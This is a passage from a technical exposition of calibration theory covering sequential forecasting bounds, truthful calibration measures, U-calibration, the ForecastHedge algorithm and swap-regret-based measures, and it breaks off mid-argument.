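An ignorant model can also be calibrated on sampled questions. It can't use the same procedure, because without feedback it has no tallies to consult, but it can state the base rate for every question without knowing anything about the individual questions. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), on the order of 1/ε² past cases are enough to estimate the base rate to within ε.

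### Stricter tests

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the events can pass any test in a very broad class, including more demanding ones. The test must end after a fixed number of rounds, and whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who states them must have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing. The forecaster must know the test, see each outcome before the next forecast and be free to randomise. Under these conditions, some random method of forecasting passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence. The proof again uses the minimax theorem, which applies because a forecaster who knew the adversary's probabilities could pass with that probability by stating them.

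Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, simplify and generalise this work, and show that randomised forecasts can pass "any given battery of statistical tests". Checking calibration on many subsequences at once therefore doesn't stop a forecaster without knowledge from passing. However, V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows that the forecasts have to become increasingly precise as the sequence goes on. If the number of possible forecasts is fixed, the randomised forecaster also fails a test modelled on Oakes's example. Foster's procedure has the same weakness, since its bound on average error never falls below 1/(2m) when m is fixed.

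Requiring that a test pass any forecaster who states the true probabilities rules out some natural tests. For example, an evaluator could reject any forecaster whose average Brier loss is above 0.1. An ignorant forecaster would usually fail this test, but so would one who correctly stated 50% for each of a series of fair coin flips. A test that demands refinement can detect ignorance, but it also rejects honest forecasters when the questions are hard.

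Sandroni's theorem relies on feedback, and tests on sampled questions can be more powerful when the model gets none. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions right on one topic and 80% on another, but has no information about which topic is which. On a sequence, it would soon learn this from the results. In a batch, it can't be calibrated on each topic except by a lucky guess, whereas a model that can predict its accuracy on each topic can be. If it stated the overall base rate of 50% for every question, it would pass a test on the pooled questions but fail on each topic.

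### How slowly the error can grow

With two outcomes, the total calibration error is T times the ECE computed from the observed frequencies. Researchers have tried for more than two decades to determine how slowly a forecaster can make the total grow against the worst adversary.

Fair coin flips give an easy lower bound. The number of heads in T flips typically differs from T/2 by about √T, so the error is at least of that order. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in 2021 that an adversary can force an error of order T^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised this to T^0.54389 and improved Foster and Vohra's upper bound to T^(2/3−c) for a small, unspecified constant c.

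These results all use a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented. One player repeatedly points at an empty cell in a row, and the other places a plus or a minus there. The second player may then remove minuses to the left of the cell and pluses to its right. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few. Each cell represents a range of probabilities, and a minus marks a forecast at which events have been too rare. The forecaster can repair the record by stating that forecast again when an event with a higher probability comes up. A plus marks a forecast at which events have been too common, which the forecaster can repair by repeating it for an event with a lower probability. In Dagan and colleagues' version, where the first player can reuse emptied cells, good strategies for the second player yield better forecasters.

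Their argument uses the minimax theorem and so gives no efficient way to compute the forecasts. Zhang gave a method whose running time grows slightly faster than T^3.5. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives a simpler strategy for the game and the first explicit exponent below 2/3. The practical gain is small so far, since the new exponent lowers the bound for a million forecasts by only about 5%, ignoring constants.

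| Bound against the worst adversary | Total error | Forecasts for an average error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable: Foster and Vohra | T^(2/3) | ε^(−3) |
| Achievable: Dai and Fishelson | T^0.66294 | ε^(−2.97) |
| Unavoidable: Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | ε^(−2.19) |
| Unavoidable: Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | ε^(−2.12) |
| Unavoidable: fair coin flips | T^0.5 | ε^(−2) |

Dagan and colleagues' adversary is oblivious, meaning that it generates the outcomes without looking at the forecasts. The difficulty therefore comes from a sequence built to be hard, not from events that react to the forecaster. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that this difficulty disappears when cases are sampled at random, and order 1/ε² cases are then enough. An evaluator with sampled questions shouldn't read the exponents in the table as required test sizes.

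Calibrating an existing forecaster on a sequence without making its score much worse is harder still. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that reducing the calibration error to ε while raising the squared loss by at most ε² takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. That is more than calibration alone requires, which fits the view that the easy ways of becoming calibrated sacrifice refinement.

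Part of the difficulty is that the ECE can jump when the forecasts barely change. If half the events happen, a constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but adding a different tiny amount to each forecast raises it to about 0.5, because no forecast repeats and each is compared with a single outcome. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) studies a measure without this jump. Smooth calibration error multiplies each error (outcome minus forecast) by a weight between −1 and 1 that changes only gradually with the forecast, and takes the largest total that any such weighting can give. Errors at neighbouring forecasts can then cancel. Ji and Gu prove that the slowest growth in this error that a forecaster can guarantee against an adversary is exactly of order √T.

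Smoothing also protects against the adversary who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501. It always rains after the first and never after the second, so the ECE is 0.501. The smooth error is only about 0.0005 per forecast, because smoothing gives the two forecasts nearly equal weights. A deterministic forecaster can keep the total smooth error to order √T on every sequence. Kleinberg and colleagues show that U-calibration error can also be kept to order √T.

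### More than two outcomes

Foster and Vohra's approach extends to K outcomes, but the number of bins grows exponentially with K. Distributions over K outcomes have K − 1 free dimensions, so a grid with spacing 1/m has about m^(K−1) cells. Balancing √(m^(K−1) T) against T/m gives m = T^(1/(K+1)) and a total error of order T^(K/(K+1)), the rate that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. Reaching an average error of ε therefore takes about (1/ε)^(K+1) rounds. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 rounds with two outcomes, 100,000 with four and 100 billion with ten.

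In 2025 Binghui Peng found an algorithm that needs K^(O(1/ε²)) rounds, which for a fixed ε is a polynomial in K of very high degree. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) obtains nearly the same bound with a simpler analysis that covers many ways of measuring the distance between distributions. In each round its forecaster draws at random from averages of past outcomes taken over different stretches of time. Like Foster's procedure, it uses no information about the events except their history.

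Both results require feedback after every round and a forecaster who randomises. In their main theorem, Fishelson and colleagues measure the error for the announced distribution over forecasts, and they separately extend the result to a single forecast drawn from that distribution. The tolerance ε must also stay fixed as K grows. If the constant in the exponent were 1, an ε of 0.1 would require K^100 rounds, which is fewer than the grid's 10^(K+1) only when K is above roughly 240. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, K^100 would be 10^500 rounds.

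No algorithm can avoid this kind of growth entirely. Peng proved a lower bound of K^(Ω(log(1/ε))) rounds, which rules out any bound polynomial in both K and 1/ε. Fishelson and colleagues strengthened it by showing that, when K is large enough compared with 1/ε, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. Their adversary is oblivious too. As with two outcomes, these bounds apply to hard sequences. On sampled questions, an ignorant forecaster can still be nearly calibrated by stating estimates of the K base rates.

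### Lowering the measured error by misreporting

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't lower its expected value by stating other probabilities. The true probabilities have no calibration error on an infinite sample, but on a finite sample they generally have some because of chance, and a forecaster can often reduce it by misreporting.

Suppose a model gives 100 independent answers and correctly estimates that 50 of them have a 40% chance of being right and the other 50 a 60% chance. If it states these probabilities, the number right in each group typically differs from the expected number by about 2.75, so the measured ECE is 0.055 on average. If it states 50% for all 100 answers, chance deviations in the two groups partly cancel, and the average ECE falls to 0.039, but the average Brier loss rises from 0.24 to 0.25. The incentive to state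 50% for every answer is much larger if each answer has a slightly different true probability, because each honest forecast is then a group of its own and the ECE of the honest forecasts is close to 0.5.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that stating the average of the true probabilities never scores worse than stating the probabilities themselves, whatever the outcomes. This holds for the ECE, its binned version, smooth calibration error and a measure of the distance to the nearest calibrated forecasts. An evaluator who selects models by their ECE on a sample therefore rewards those that give vaguer probabilities.

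A forecaster that gets feedback during a sequence can also misstate later probabilities to make its record look better calibrated. Suppose it has honestly marked 100 answers "50%" and only 47 were right. If it is certain of its next six answers, it can mark them "50%" too, making the record 53 right out of 106, which is perfectly calibrated. Dawid noted in 1982 that forecasters might "cheat" to improve their apparent calibration, but that this would not protect them if calibration were checked on arbitrary subsequences. In this example, a check on the last six answers would show that all six were right, though each was marked "50%".

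*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of these incentives. It assesses a measure's truthfulness gap by comparing the error of honest forecasts with the lowest error achievable by a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Smooth calibration error has a large gap even for fair coin flips. Over T flips, stating 50% every time leaves an error of order √T, while a forecaster who leans slightly above or below 50% to offset past errors can keep it to a power of log T. The paper's remedy is to compute the smooth error on a random subset of the rounds, so the forecaster doesn't know which past errors to offset. Honest forecasts then come within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error.

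U-calibration has the same defect. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that an honest forecaster's error can grow as √T while a strategic forecaster's stays constant. Each proper loss rewards honesty on its own, but U-calibration uses whichever loss is worst once the outcomes are known, so a forecaster can gain by guarding against that choice. They construct a subsampled measure that protects users who act on the forecasts and, for independent events, is truthful up to a constant factor. They also prove that, without such restrictions on the events, any measure that protects all users and gives correct forecasts a low error must be untruthful on some sequences.

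Hartline, Hu and Wu completely remove the incentive to misreport when the questions are sampled and their outcomes are independent. Their measure splits the forecasts into two groups at a random threshold, adds the squares of each group's total error, and averages the result over all thresholds. The variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the forecasts are grouped, so regrouping them can't reduce the expected contribution of chance, and misreporting can only add a squared bias. In the example with 100 answers, the expected sum of squares is 24 for the honest forecasts, 24 if the model states 50% throughout, and 49 if it states 45% throughout. The measure no longer rewards the vaguer 50% forecasts, but it doesn't penalise them either, because they are also calibrated.

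## Regret under every bounded proper loss with two outcomes

A calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies, whereas a user of the forecasts cares about gains and losses. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define an error directly from users' losses. The U-calibration error of a set of forecasts is the largest regret they have under any proper loss with values between −1 and 1:

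UCal = max over ℓ of [Σ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − Σ ℓ(β, yₜ)].

The error is never negative, because a loss that doesn't depend on the forecast is proper and has zero regret. Dividing by T gives the error per forecast. Every user with bounded utilities corresponds to a bounded proper loss, so if the error is 0.05 per forecast, no user whose utilities lie between −1 and 1 would have gained more than 0.05 per decision by ignoring the forecasts and acting on the base rate.

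### Calibrated forecasts always pass

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the U-calibration error is at most four times the total calibration error. The proof is short if we start from the split of a proper loss into calibration and refinement. Group the forecasts by stated probability p, and let q be the observed frequency in a group. The regret per forecast is then

Σ (n/T) d(p, q) − Σ (n/T) d(β, q),

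where d(p, q) is the gap at q between the arch f and the line that touches it at p. The second sum is never negative, so the regret is at most the first sum. At p the line and the arch have the same height. For a loss between −1 and 1, both have slopes between −2 and 2, so on the way from p to q each of them rises or falls by at most 2|p − q|. The gap at q is therefore at most 4|p − q|. Averaging over the groups gives a regret per forecast of at most 4 × ECE under every bounded proper loss.

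The factor of 4 can't be lowered. Suppose a model states 51% for every answer and 41% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0.1. A user who relies on the stated 51% to bet 1 at even odds on each answer will bet that it is right, and lose 0.18 per answer on average. If the user had relied on the base rate of 41% instead, they would have bet against every answer and gained 0.18. The regret is therefore 0.36, and it approaches the bound of 0.4 as the stated probability and the base rate fall towards 50% and 40%.

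Any method for producing calibrated forecasts on a sequence therefore also protects users from large regret. For example, Foster and Vohra's forecaster keeps the regret of every user with a bounded loss to order T^(2/3). However, a method that protects users in this way need not produce calibrated forecasts. The reason is easiest to see after reducing the infinitely many losses to a family with one parameter.

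### From all losses to V-shaped losses

The V-shaped loss with threshold v has the concave function f(q) = −|q − v|, an upside-down V with its corner at v. It is the loss of a user who bets for the event when the forecast p is above v and against it when p is below v. Betting for the event gains 1 − v if it happens and loses v if it doesn't, and betting against it has the opposite payoffs. Qiao and Zhao write the loss as (v − x) · sgn(p − v), where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero.

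The earlier bettor at 9-to-1 odds has the V-shaped loss with threshold 0.1. The user who relied on answers marked above 75% and ignored the rest has a slightly different loss. Ignoring an answer neither gains nor loses anything, whereas betting against it could do either, so this user's regret is exactly half the regret under the V-shaped loss with threshold 0.75.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that every bounded proper loss for two outcomes is a mixture of V-shaped losses. Suppose first that the arch f consists of straight pieces that meet at corners v₁, …, vₖ. An upside-down V has slope 1 before its corner and −1 after it, a drop of 2. If the slope of f drops by 2λᵢ at vᵢ, subtracting λᵢ copies of the V-shape at vᵢ removes that corner. Once all the corners are gone, only a straight line is left. A loss with a straight line for its arch gives all forecasts the same total, so it contributes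 nothing to regret. Hence

Reg(ℓ) = λ₁ Reg(v₁) + … + λₖ Reg(vₖ),

where Reg(v) is the regret under the V-shaped loss with threshold v. The weights are never negative, because the slope of a concave function only falls. It can fall from 2 to −2 at most, a total drop of 4, so the weights add up to at most 2. Smooth arches are limits of arches with many small corners, and the same bound holds for them.

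The regret under any bounded proper loss is therefore at most twice the largest V-shaped regret. Kleinberg and colleagues call this largest value the V-calibration error, and their Theorem 8 states that

½ UCal ≤ VCal ≤ UCal.

A forecaster with no regret for any user who chooses between two actions thus has none for users with more actions either.

In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) trace the mixture to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989), and extend it to forecasts of means and quantiles. The Brier loss weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, so its regret is the average of the V-shaped regrets. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting a forecaster's average loss against the threshold, in a graph they call a Murphy diagram. Their threshold losses are half the size of the V-shaped losses, so if an evaluator adds a curve for the constant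 forecast β, the V-calibration error per forecast is twice the greatest height of the forecaster's curve above the constant forecast's curve.

The reduction is also useful while forecasts are still coming in. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a procedure that tracks a forecaster's regret at a finite set of thresholds and switches to a different forecaster if the regret at any of them becomes large.

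### Computing the error from a list of forecasts

A forecast affects regret at threshold v only if it lies on the other side of v from the base rate, since otherwise the user takes the same action with either. Take a threshold at or above β. Let N be the number of forecasts above v, and M the number of those cases in which the event happened. In these N cases the user bets for the event, but would have bet against it given only the base rate. The switch gains 2(1 − v) for each event and costs 2v for each non-event, so

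Reg(v) = 2v(N − M) − 2(1 − v)M = 2(vN − M).

For a threshold at or below β, let N and M instead count the cases with forecasts below v. The signs reverse, giving Reg(v) = 2(M − vN). These two formulas are equivalent to Theorem 9 of Kleinberg and colleagues, which uses the distributions of forecasts among events and among non-events.

As the threshold moves away from the base rate, the regret rises in a straight line until the threshold reaches the next forecast, where N and M change. The stated probabilities are therefore the only places to check:

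1. Compute the base rate β and sort the forecasts.
2. For each stated probability p above β, count the cases with forecasts of p or more (N) and the events among them (M), and compute 2(pN − M).
3. For each stated probability p below β, count the cases with forecasts of p or less (N) and the events among them (M), and compute 2(M − pN).
4. The largest of these numbers is the V-calibration error. If all of them are negative, the error is 0.

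The model in the earlier example wrote "80%" on 600 answers, of which 420 were right, and "50%" on 400, of which 200 were right, so the base rate is 0.62. The result is 2(0.8 × 600 − 420) = 120 for 0.8 and 2(200 − 0.5 × 400) = 0 for 0.5. The V-calibration error is therefore 120, or 0.12 per answer. At a threshold of 0.75 the regret is 2(450 − 420) = 60, twice the 30 lost by the user who relied on answers marked above 75%.

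The exact U-calibration error needs one more step, because a single V-shaped loss doesn't use the whole range from −1 to 1. Its values span only 2v when the event doesn't happen and 2(1 − v) when it does, whereas a bounded loss may span 2 in both cases. A mixture with weights λᵢ is therefore allowed exactly when

Σ λᵢvᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ λᵢ(1 − vᵢ) ≤ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives the same limit of 2 on the total weight. Maximising the total regret is then a linear program with two constraints, so some optimal solution uses at most two thresholds, and the worst-off user never needs more than three actions. For the 1,000 answers, putting a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 on the threshold 0.8 maximises the total regret and gives a U-calibration error of 150, or 0.15 per answer.

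### Why overconfidence fails and underconfidence passes

Suppose a forecaster divides the cases into two equal groups, and the event happens in 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The base rate is 0.5. The table shows how the errors depend on the probabilities the forecaster states for each group.

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Regret per forecast, Brier loss | V-calibration error per forecast | U-calibration error per forecast |
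|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are overconfident. Half the forecasts are 0.9, and the event happens in 80% of those cases, so the regret per forecast at a threshold just below 0.9 is 2(0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4) = 0.1. The regret at a threshold just above 0.1 is the same by symmetry. For example, a user with a threshold of 0.85 bets for the event whenever the forecast is 0.9 and loses an average of 0.05 per bet, when the opposite bet would have gained an average of 0.05.

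Here the U-calibration error is the full factor of 2 larger than the V-calibration error, because one user can lose from both the high and the low forecasts. Suppose a user may bet either way or abstain, and gains 0.2 from a right bet but loses 1.8 from a wrong one, so betting is worthwhile only at 90% confidence or more. If the user accepts bets at exactly 90%, the forecasts lead to a bet in every case, and the average result is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.8 = −0.2. If the user had relied on the base rate instead, they would always have abstained and lost nothing.

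The forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 are underconfident by as much as the other forecasts are overconfident. Both sets have the same ECE and Brier loss, but the underconfident set has a U-calibration error of zero. At a threshold just below 0.7, its regret per forecast is 2(0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4) = −0.1, so the user gains. At thresholds above 0.7 or below 0.3, the user acts as they would on the base rate, so the regret is zero.

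The same reasoning applies whenever a forecast lies between the base rate and the true frequency. If a user's threshold is between the base rate and the forecast, the forecast changes the user's action. The true frequency is on the same side of the threshold as the forecast, so the change is right on average. If the threshold is anywhere else, the forecast doesn't change the action. Moving forecasts towards the base rate can therefore reduce users' gains, but it can't leave them worse off than if they had used the base rate.

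A forecaster can have a large calibration error and zero U-calibration error. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who states 1/4 in half the cases, where the event never happens, and 3/4 in the other half, where it always does. The ECE is 0.25 and the U-calibration error is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which the forecasts are all different and all within 0.001 of 50%, above it when the event happens and below it when it doesn't. The ECE is almost 0.5, but no user has any regret.

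This tolerance also creates an incentive to hedge, one of two sources of dishonesty that Qiao and Zhao identify in U-calibration. Suppose a test has 50 cases from each group. With honest forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, the measured error is positive whenever fewer than 40 events happen in the first group or more than 10 in the second, which occurs by chance in 66% of tests. With hedged forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3, the thresholds become 35 and 15, and only 6% of tests have a positive error. A developer who selects models by measured U-calibration error would therefore tend to choose the hedged forecasts.

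Qiao and Zhao's step calibration error removes the advantage of this kind of hedging. It sums outcome minus forecast over the cases with forecasts of at most α, then takes the largest absolute total over all α. It is 0.05 per forecast for both the overconfident and underconfident forecasts. A low step calibration error still guarantees low regret for every user, up to a constant factor.

### A forecaster whose gains and losses cancel

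Forecasts that are too high, rather than too timid, can also pass. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the event happens in each of the first T/2 rounds and in none of the last T/2. The forecaster always states the running average, the share of past rounds in which the event happened. The forecast is therefore 1 throughout the first half and falls gradually to 0.5 over the second, although the event no longer happens.

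The base rate is 0.5, and no forecast is below it. For a threshold v above 0.5, the running average stays above v until round T/(2v), so N = T/(2v). All the events come first, so M = T/2. Then vN = T/2 = M, and the regret is zero at every threshold, apart from rounding that becomes negligible as T grows. By the factor-2 theorem, the U-calibration error per forecast also tends to zero.

A user with a threshold of 0.7 bets for the event throughout the first half and gains 0.3 × T/2 = 0.15T. The user then keeps betting for it for another 0.214T rounds, until the average falls below 0.7, and loses 0.7 × 0.214T = 0.15T, which exactly cancels the gain. Both amounts double when the comparison is with a user who always bets against the event.

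The later forecasts are useless as probabilities because they range from 0.5 to 1 for an event that never happens, and the ECE is about 0.35. Grouping nearby forecasts doesn't remove the miscalibration, since every forecast between 0.65 and 0.85 comes from the second half and the errors in that range all have the same sign. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the forecasts also fail smooth calibration and several related criteria. The miscalibration here is real, whereas the forecasts that all lay within 0.001 of 50% had a large ECE mainly because none of them repeated.

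### What a low error certifies

If the U-calibration error is near zero, no user with a bounded loss who acted on the forecasts as stated would have done appreciably better by using the base rate instead. Events given a probability of 80% may still not happen about 80% of the time, and the forecasts may contain no information, since always stating the base rate also gives an error near zero.

Calibration fails to follow because the comparison uses one constant for the whole set. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) makes the difference precise. Under a given proper loss, a group's contribution to the calibration error is the regret within that group, measured against the group's own base rate. In the group marked "0.7" above, the event happens 80% of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.75 bets against it there and loses 0.05 per bet, when betting for it would have gained 0.05.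 Compared with the overall base rate of 0.5, which leads to the same losing bets, the user has no regret. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts are calibrated exactly when no bounded user has regret against alternatives that may differ from one forecast value to another. (Swap regret is a comparison of this kind.)

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the weaker guarantee is often enough. They find the case for calibration clearest in strategic settings, where whoever controls the event cares about what the user does. In a repeated game, an opponent can exploit a player who has low regret only against fixed actions, and the stronger guarantee prevents this. If all players have low swap regret, their play also converges to a correlated equilibrium, a standard solution concept in game theory. For events that don't respond to the user's actions, such as the weather, Kleinberg and colleagues write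 that "it is not obvious what benefits calibrated forecasts provide over U-calibrated forecasts".

Recalibrating the underconfident forecasts from 0.7 to 0.8 would gain the user with a threshold of 0.75 an extra 0.1 on half the cases, and that gain does not depend on strategy. A user with a record of past outcomes could make this correction alone, but many users of a published probability have no such record. The argument is stronger if the purpose is only to establish that trusting the forecasts does no harm compared with the base rate, and weaker if users want to get as much as possible from the forecasts or read the numbers as frequencies.

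### ForecastHedge

U-calibration also has a practical advantage on sequences, because a forecaster can guarantee a smaller error. Forecasting the running average did well in the example above but can fail on others. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the event happens in every odd round and in no even round. The running average is then exactly 0.5 before each odd round and slightly above 0.5 before each even one. A user with a threshold of 0.5 who doesn't bet when the forecast is exactly 0.5 bets only in the even rounds and loses 0.5 each time, for a total regret of T/4.

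No other deterministic rule can succeed. If an adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, a user with a threshold of 0.5 has a regret of at least T/2. The forecaster therefore has to randomise, as with calibration.

ForecastHedge, the algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues, draws each forecast from a distribution centred near the running average. It adapts Hedge, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between actions when the outcomes may follow no pattern. Hedge takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to η times the action's total past gain, where η controls how quickly it responds to experience. For a user with threshold v, after t − 1 rounds with an average outcome of x̄, betting for the event would have gained (t − 1)(x̄ − v) in total, and betting against it the negative of that. Hedge therefore bets against the event with probability

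S(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2η(t − 1)(v − x̄))).

A forecaster who doesn't know v can't run Hedge for the user. But S(v) rises with v, so it can serve as the cumulative distribution of a random forecast. ForecastHedge draws pₜ so that pₜ ≤ v with probability S(v) for every 0 ≤ v < 1, and assigns the remaining probability to pₜ = 1. The same draw works for every threshold v, because a user with that threshold bets against the event with probability S(v), as if running Hedge.

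Suppose T = 10,000, for which the algorithm sets η = 1/√T = 0.01, and the event has happened in 60% of the rounds so far. After 100 rounds, the forecasts still vary widely, with a 23% chance of stating 0 and a 31% chance of stating 1. After 1,000 rounds, a forecast has a 76% chance of lying between 0.5 and 0.7. Near the end, it has about a 96% chance of being within 0.02 of the running average.

Hedge with two actions has an expected regret of order √T on every sequence, so each threshold user does too. But the evaluator picks the worst threshold after seeing the draws, and the largest of many regrets can exceed all of their expected values. Kleinberg and colleagues bound the expected value of this largest regret when the outcomes are fixed in advance. The draws are then independent, and they affect a user's regret only through N and M, the two counts in the threshold formulas. Neither count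 can increase as the threshold moves away from the base rate. For sums of independent random functions that move in only one direction, chance deviations stay of order √T at all thresholds simultaneously. The expected V-calibration error is therefore of order √T, and the factor-2 theorem gives the same order for the expected U-calibration error.

No forecaster can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, a user with a threshold of 0.5 can't expect to gain anything, but always betting on whichever side turned out to be more common would have gained about 0.4√T on average. Calibration on sequences is strictly harder, because an adversary can force the total calibration error to grow faster than √T. Like Foster's procedure, ForecastHedge works without any knowledge of the subject.

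This protection increases some users' regret. Luo and colleagues prove that the running average has a regret of at most 2 + 2G ln T under any bounded proper loss whose values at two forecasts differ by no more than G times the distance between them. For the Brier loss, G = 2, so the running average's regret over a million forecasts is at most about 57. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that ForecastHedge can do worse. If the event never happens, ForecastHedge still states 1 with a probability of at least 12% in each of roughly the √T rounds after the first. Each such forecast has a Brier loss of 1, so the expected total over a million rounds is at least 119.

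The early draws add so much loss because ForecastHedge's forecasts have a spread of about √T/t in round t, which is far too wide at the start. Frongillo and colleagues instead add noise with a standard deviation of about 1/√t to the running average and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. Under the Brier loss, noise raises the expected loss by its variance, about 1/t in round t, which adds up to only about ln T over T rounds. Each threshold user still behaves like someone running Hedge, but with a response rate that falls over time, so the expected regret under every bounded proper loss remains of order √T.

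## Swap regret, and what a sample can estimate

The forecaster who states 0.7 and 0.3 for events that happen 80% and 20% of the time has a U-calibration error of zero, because no user would do better with the base rate. Some users would do better if they treated 0.7 as 0.8 and 0.3 as 0.2, and swap regret measures how much better. The largest swap regret over all bounded decision problems is zero only for calibrated forecasts, but a sample is often not enough to estimate it.

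### Replacing each action separately

A user's swap regret is the most they could have gained per forecast by following a rule that replaces each action with another:

SR = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)].

Here aₜ is the user's action at time t and σ is the replacement rule. For example, σ might replace leaving an umbrella at home with carrying it, and keep every other action the same. Ordinary regret compares the user only with someone who takes the same action every time.

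Suppose a user of the 0.7 and 0.3 forecasts has the V-shaped loss with a threshold just below 0.3, and so bets for the event every time. After a forecast of 0.3 the event happens 20% of the time, so each of those bets loses 0.1 on average, and the opposite bet would have gained 0.1. The difference is 0.2, and half the forecasts are 0.3, so the user gives up an average of 0.1 per forecast.

This user only ever takes one action, and replacing it everywhere would not help. The user can gain the 0.1 only by treating a bet after "0.3" and a bet after "0.7" as different actions. Hu and Wu call this finer version of swap regret "prediction swap regret". It can exceed swap regret in a single decision problem, but the two have the same maximum over all problems, because some problems have a separate action for every forecast.

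Prediction swap regret equals the calibration term in a proper loss's decomposition, Σ (n/T) d(p, q). This is because the best replacement action after a forecast p is the one suited to the observed frequency q, and switching to it gains d(p, q) per case.

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest swap regret that users who take the forecasts at face value can have in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1, whatever the number of actions. Regrets on this scale are half as large as they would be with utilities between −1 and 1. When both are measured on the same scale, the U-calibration error is never more than the CDL.

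The 0.7 and 0.3 forecasts have a CDL of 0.1. The worst-off user gets 1 for a right bet, 0 for a wrong one and slightly more than 0.7 for abstaining. A user who trusts the forecasts always abstains, although betting on the more likely outcome would be right 80% of the time.

### Between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE

Calibrated forecasts have a CDL of zero. At each stated probability, the event happens as often as stated, so no other action would do better on average than the one that looks best under the forecast.

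The converse follows from a decision problem in which a user names a number a between 0 and 1 and receives utility 1 − (a − y)². A user who trusts the forecast names p. Replacing p with the observed frequency q raises the average utility over the forecasts of p by (p − q)², so the swap regret is Σ (n/T)(p − q)², which is Murphy's reliability term. If the CDL is zero, this sum is zero, and every stated probability equals its observed frequency.

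The same user provides a lower bound. The average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap, so the CDL is at least ECE². The upper bound comes from the earlier result that d(p, q) is at most 4|p − q| for losses between −1 and 1, which becomes 2|p − q| on the narrower range. Hence

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The model that states 51% for every answer when 41% are right has an ECE of 0.1 and a CDL of 0.196, because one user can lose on every forecast. If a model instead uses 100 stated probabilities equally often, and each is one percentage point too high, the ECE is 0.01 but the CDL is only about 0.0002. Any threshold lies between the stated probability and the true frequency for just one of the 100 values, so a user with a single threshold loses on at most 1% of the forecasts.

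Because of this gap, a forecaster predicting a sequence can make CDL fall faster than ECE. Suppose a forecaster uses √T bins equally often, and the frequency in each bin is off by about T^(−1/4), as expected from chance alone. The ECE is then about T^(−1/4). A user with one threshold is affected only by bins within about T^(−1/4) of it, so the loss is of order T^(−1/4) × T^(−1/4) = T^(−1/2). Hu and Wu use this observation to build an efficient randomised algorithm whose expected CDL is of order (log T)/√T against any adversary. No forecaster can guarantee an ECE that falls this fast. Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi gave a similar bound in 2024, but theirs grew with the user's number of actions.

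### A calibrated model that looks miscalibrated

An evaluator working from a sample of questions needs a measure that is testable, meaning that a finite sample can estimate it reliably. A measure is actionable if it bounds what users lose by acting on the forecasts. The CDL is actionable by definition, but *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows with a short example that it is not testable.

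Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, with so many decimal places that none repeats. Its CDL is zero. In a sample of T forecasts, every group contains a single case. The user who names a number can therefore use a replacement rule that sends each forecast pₜ to the outcome yₜ that followed it. This gains (pₜ − yₜ)² each time, which is at least 1/9, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and the forecast is at least 1/3 away from both. The plug-in estimate of the CDL is therefore at least 1/9 for every sample size. (The swap regret in this example is typically about 0.24.)

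So no measure can both bound the swap regret of every face-value user on every dataset, including the sample itself, and tend to zero as a sample from a calibrated model grows.

### Why a cleverer estimator doesn't help

The following argument shows that no other method of using a sample can recover the true value either. Suppose there are N possible forecasts, all very close to 0.5, where N is enormous. In population A, each outcome is a fresh fair coin flip. In population B, someone has flipped one coin in advance for each possible forecast, and the result determines whether the event always or never happens after that forecast.

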